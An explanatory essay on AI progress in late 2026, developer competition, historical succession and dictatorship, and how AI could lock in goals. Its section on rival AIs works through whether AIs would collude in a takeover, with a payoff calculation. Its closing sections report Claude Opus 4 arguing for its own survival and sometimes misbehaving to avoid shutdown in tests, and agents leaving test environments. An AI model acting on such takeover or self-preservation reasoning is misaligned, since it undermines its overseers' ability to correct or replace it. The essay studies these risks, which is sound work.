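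A two-week doubling time would require progress almost nine times as fast as a four-month one. In Cotra's simple model, capability depends on both chips and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through software alone means improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. By the same arithmetic, a ninefold pace would take roughly 80 to 290 times as much labour, before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find.

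Copies of a model might supply that labour, but they would still need chips for their experiments. Tom Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he considers it plausible that they will slow progress later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all expect that in 2027 AIs doing research without humans will probably become more useful to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. A two-week doubling is therefore still speculative, but we can't dismiss it just because nobody has seen one.

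### How close the developers are in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Google's Gemini 4 is not far behind. None of them is close to dominating anyone by itself. Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

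The best models with freely available weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading models. Their developers have fewer advanced chips, but they can catch up partly through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because developers pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it repeatedly.

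An American official told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies said engineering, algorithms and data mattered as much. American developers also build on Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American products that run on Chinese open models.

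Distillation helps a follower stay close behind but not overtake, and it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation would also stop working when a lead mattered most, because rivals cannot collect answers from a model that its developer keeps private.

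The leading companies already have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, so no one can tell from public rankings how far ahead any company is. The companies also protect the methods behind their models. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the October assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers." Spies might still get such secrets, as they did in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union based its first atomic bomb closely on the American design used at Nagasaki.

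### Two companies find weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had independently used unreleased models to discover weaknesses in cryptography that helps keep the internet secure. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies saw no immediate danger to the public and said that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both had promptly told the US government.

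A practical attack on widely used cryptography could let its owner read private messages or impersonate trusted computers. Two companies found weaknesses in such cryptography within what they call "recent months", which suggests that the leading company is not far ahead of its rivals. If only one company had been able to find them, it might have had a dangerous secret for years. But the companies' statement gives no exact dates and does not say whether they found the same weaknesses, so the gap could have been days or months. They also warn that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

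Short leads are less reassuring when defence is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years, and are now hurrying to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker who found a practical method tomorrow would have months to use it even against these two companies, which are among the world's most capable at software, and probably longer against everyone else. A rival with the same method would not make the victims any safer just by having it. Rivals can protect others only by warning them, as these two companies did, or by helping them fix the weakness.

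### Whether rival AIs would keep one another in check

A balance of power between companies or governments depends on each being able to rely on its own AI. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that this balance would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' combined numbers and resources compared with those of people, regardless of who had built the AIs. He compares such a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Until the AIs saw such a chance, they would mostly behave well, so people would keep giving them more work and machines to control.

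Critics answer that AIs with different makers and aims have reasons to oppose one another. Suppose ruling alone would be worth 100 to an AI, its present situation is worth 30, and a failed takeover or a betrayal would leave it with 0. Another AI offers it half the world in return for help with a takeover that has a 60% chance of success. If it fully trusts the offer, joining is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, the same as refusing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner would betray it afterwards, joining is worth only 15. It might do better by reporting the plot, especially if its owners would reward it.

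The answer changes if the AI values its present situation less. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months might place almost no value on that situation, and would then have little to lose by joining. AIs might also be able to check one another's promises in ways that human conspirators cannot, though nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights. And models from different companies may be more alike than they seem, since they learn from much the same text and, through distillation, from one another's answers.

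Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, guessed in 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover would involve coordination between AIs at different companies. He thinks several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. But he thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even if each had a different purpose.

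Rival AIs would protect people only if some of the stronger ones wanted people to stay in control, or if people kept enough power that the AIs needed their help. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, but their rivalry did not protect Poland, their weaker neighbour. Each tried to stop the others from gaining too much, and they preserved the balance by dividing up all of Poland in three rounds between 1772 and 1795.

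## Death and succession

Napoleon's enemies had to unite to defeat him. Alexander the Great never lost a major battle, but he fell ill and died in Babylon in June 323 BC, aged 32. His empire, which stretched from Greece to the Indus valley, began to break up almost at once.

Ancient writers report that two senior generals urged Alexander to father an heir before he invaded Asia, but he would not wait. When he died, his wife Roxana was pregnant, and his closest adult male relative was a half-brother who seems to have had a mental disability. The generals made the half-brother king, added the baby as joint king after he was born, and fought over who would govern for them. The first regent's own officers murdered him within three years. By about 309 BC rivals had killed both kings, and the leading generals soon began calling themselves kings.

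Genghis Khan died in 1227, in his sixties, and his heirs went on conquering for more than thirty years. They took the rest of northern China, most of Russia and, in 1258, Baghdad. Genghis had settled who would succeed him about eight years before his death. According to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a thirteenth-century chronicle, his two eldest sons quarrelled so bitterly that he chose the third, Ögedei, and the others promised to support Ögedei. The youngest son, Tolui, had most of the army and governed for two years, but he stood aside when an assembly of nobles confirmed Ögedei in 1229.

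Later successions went worse. After Ögedei died in 1241, the Mongols had no khan for almost five years. When his nephew Möngke died in 1259, two of Möngke's brothers each got an assembly to proclaim him khan. They fought for four years, and the empire split into four states.

Luck explains part of the difference, since Genghis had not yet united the Mongols at 32, the age at which Alexander died. But Genghis had also broken up most of the old tribes, mixed their men in army units of ten, a hundred and a thousand, and chosen the commanders himself, so few commanders had followers of their own. Alexander's generals, by contrast, took over whole provinces and used them to raise armies.

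The Mongols also came to accept only Genghis's descendants as khans. More than a century later Timur, who conquered much of central Asia and the Middle East, still ruled in the name of puppet khans because he did not belong to the family. This custom kept generals off the throne but did not settle which descendant should rule, and by 1260 several of Genghis's grandsons had their own lands and armies.

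### What survives a dictator's death

Most modern regimes outlast their rulers, as Genghis's did. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examines all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. It concludes that death in office, unlike most ways of losing power, rarely leads to political change. Their summary for the politics site Good Authority gives the main figures and uses "regime" to mean the group in power and its rules for governing.

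| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

The comparison does not show that a ruler's death makes a regime safer, because coups and revolts happen when a regime is already in trouble. The rulers who died in office had lasted 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so most of them had insiders who were content with the system. Those insiders had good reason to agree quickly on a successor, because they could lose their privileges in a fight. About 22% of regimes that depended heavily on one man, without a strong party or army, collapsed when he died, compared with 6% of other regimes.

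Death therefore ends a person's control much more reliably than it ends the system that person built, but the system's aims can change afterwards. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) treats succession as the weak point of regimes that try to remake their people by force. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and the Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Yet their successors made changes that neither man would have wanted. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers, while Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands.

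Caplan thinks the new leaders abandoned the old policies because they were no longer willing to accept the harm, not because the policies had become unworkable. He points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were better. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then learn little from other countries and fall behind them. Caplan argues that a world government would solve this problem for a tyrant, because a totalitarian state with no outside world to compare itself with or compete against could stagnate safely.

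As Caplan admits, this theory rests on very few cases. But milder successors seem to be fairly common. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who ruled for 20 years or more. Since repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign, some of this easing may just be a return to normal.

### The danger of naming an heir

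A ruler who wants his system to last should name a successor, but the successor then has a reason to want him gone. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 and kept much of the real power as head of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and had some of his allies arrested. A ruler can be in danger even when an heir is only expected. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

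Leaving the succession open creates a different problem. As the ruler ages, his supporters can't count on anyone to reward them after his death, so they start to look for a new patron or plan a coup. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, solves both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is usually young enough to wait for the ruler to die.

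*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compared primogeniture with election, in which nobles usually chose among members of the royal family, and with seniority, in which the ruler's brother came before his sons. The second row of the table includes monarchs whom domestic opponents murdered or forced to abdicate, and those who died in civil wars.

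| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to opponents at home | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state, in case only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. The risk of losing the throne was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. The risk was highest under seniority, even though seniority also made the next ruler clear. This is probably because a brother of nearly the same age could not count on outliving the king. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of his own age.

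They also found that kings succeeded by their brothers were about four times as likely to lose the throne as kings succeeded by their sons. That figure probably exaggerates the danger from brothers, because a successful coup often keeps the king's son from inheriting, whoever leads it.

Royal deaths still caused plenty of bloodshed, including civil and international wars, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a later book on 27 European monarchies, which found fewer civil wars when monarchs died, and longer dynasties, under primogeniture.

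States that used primogeniture also seem to have lasted longer. Of the 19 that used it throughout their existence, ten survived to the end of the period and only one, Mallorca, fell to a conqueror. All 11 that kept to election or seniority disappeared, nine of them through conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, since many other things affect whether a state survives.

### Why talent fades in a family

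Primogeniture gives the throne to the eldest son whether or not he can govern. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, kings in states with primogeniture lost their thrones to foreign enemies more often than other kings did, and Kokkonen and Sundell suspect that inexperienced or inept heirs were to blame. The advantages of stability took two or three centuries to outweigh this disadvantage.

The children of exceptional people are usually less exceptional. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. (Strictly, it is the part of those differences that parents pass on in a simple additive way.) If the parents are a and b standard deviations above average, the expected score of their child is:

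h² × (a + b) / 2

Suppose heritability is 0.5, the ruler is 4 SD above average and the ruler's partner is 1 SD above. The parents' average is 2.5 SD, so their child's expected score is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 SD. If that child also has a partner 1 SD above average, the grandchild's expected score is about 0.6 SD by the same formula.

The second figure is a little too low. The ruler got to 4 SD partly through upbringing and luck, which the child does not inherit, but the family loses that part of its advantage only once. We should expect genes to account for 2 of the ruler's 4 SD and 0.5 of the partner's 1 SD. The child inherits half of each, or 1.25 SD in total. The grandchild inherits half of that and half of the 0.5 SD carried by the child's partner, or about 0.9 SD. By either method, most of the ruler's advantage is gone by the second generation.

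Individual children vary widely around these averages, with a spread of about 0.94 SD. The ruler's child therefore has about 1 chance in 600 of reaching 4 SD. That is about 50 times a random person's chance, but a country of 30 million has almost a thousand people at that level, nearly all of them from other families.

The calculation leaves out what a ruler can teach an heir. Alexander's father, Philip II of Macedon, had built the army that Alexander led and had begun the war against Persia. But their talents did not last into a third generation. Modern successors often disappoint as well, even when they are not relatives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and Miguel Díaz-Canel in Cuba, who both seemed less skilled at keeping control than their predecessors.

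### If rulers did not age

Caplan thought the most dangerous technologies would be those that helped totalitarian regimes with succession, such as life extension. He thought Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance for Stalin at 80%.

The podcast's next guest, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, disagreed. He had estimated from data on past political leaders that autocrats who did not age would rule, on average, about four years longer than the typical 12 or so. The gain is small because most autocrats lose power to the people around them long before old age matters.

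Age matters much more for a small group of dictators than for the average one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years and concentrated power in their own hands. Death in office ended 40% of these reigns, and 50% where the leader was 65 or older. An end to ageing would therefore make little difference to most dictators but could greatly prolong the rule of the few who had already defeated their rivals. Anyone who had taken over the world would be in that group. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, who is investigating whether better medicine or better ways of holding on to power explain the rise.

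### How AI could keep goals fixed

A developer who restores a model from its saved weights gets exactly the same model back, however long the file has been in storage. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman used this to argue that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They were writing about AI that can do everything people can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

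1. The founders store their goals in digital minds that understand them, as well as in documents. People argue over what the authors of an old constitution meant, but an institution could restart a stored mind and ask it about a new case.
2. The institution keeps many copies in different places, compares them regularly and repairs any errors.
3. AI systems that share the goals do all the important work. The institution tests them against the stored originals and replaces any that have drifted.
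4. The institution becomes strong enough to defeat rebels and outside enemies, so nobody can change its goals by force.

The second step is the easiest to defend. Suppose a model's file has 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. If the owner keeps several copies and once a year resets each bit to its value in most of the copies, an error survives only if the same bit has flipped in most of them.

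| Copies | Errors that survive the yearly repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 30 a year |
| 5 | 1 every 10,000 years |
| 7 | 1 every 3 billion years |

Real error-correcting codes achieve this with much less storage. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they do, accidental decay would hardly matter. The assumption would not hold if a war destroyed all the copies or one official could order their deletion.

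The other steps are more doubtful. In today's models, knowledge and the tendency to pursue particular goals are mixed together in the same weights, and behaviour also depends on the model's surroundings, as the experiments on cheating agents showed. A copy that never learned anything new would keep its original tendencies, but after a few centuries it might understand too little of the world to give useful advice. If it did learn, its aims could shift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would guard against this by having other copies check it, but all the copies might make the same mistake.

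The founders would also have to give the AI the right goals, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Any mistake in those goals would last as long as the rest of what the founders set up.

The fourth step assumes that the institution already dominates the world. The three writers imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create it. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours does not consider this kind of outcome particularly likely, because the regime would face serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad. Caplan also doubted that a breakthrough in AI could lead to world government, because he thought modern communications would stop the first country from keeping it to itself for long enough. Even so, he guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least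 another thousand (Econlib, 2008).

If someone did gain that much power, AI officials who never aged or changed their minds would remove the weakness Caplan found in earlier regimes. They would not lose faith after seeing how people lived elsewhere, and no reformer could rise through their ranks. A human dictator would still die, but he could leave them in charge with orders to carry out his wishes.

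Until then, an AI with rivals would face much the same dilemma as Caplan's dictators. If it stayed the same, newer systems would overtake it. If it retrained itself or built a more capable successor, it would have to make sure that the new version had the same aims, a problem human developers have not solved. With fewer competitors, it could improve more slowly and check each new version's aims more carefully.

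### How long models last now

In practice, AI models stay in use for much less time than dictators stay in power. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and retired it in June 2026. By then Anthropic had released five newer versions of Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and after the retirement date requests to it on the company's own platforms fail.

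Developers retire old models to make room for new ones, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. They train each new model afresh, often with revised standards for how it should behave, so it may not share its predecessor's aims. An AI that wanted to control the future would currently have about a year before a different model replaced it.

But Anthropic does not destroy the old weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences about future models, though it does not promise to act on them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*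 that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full deprecation process, in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the company gave it a newsletter after the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

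One reason for these policies is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other options, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. A model in this position resembles a king's ageing brother, who has to act soon or not at all. If it can expect its owner to keep its weights and perhaps run it again, it has less reason to take risks now. A promise to keep the weights may not reassure a model that cares mainly about what happens in the world, because stored weights can do nothing until someone runs them.

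Owners can also switch a model off, as long as it runs only on computers they control. Agents have already left their developers' test environments. And once a company publishes a model's weights, as several Chinese developers do, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, whatever the company later decides.
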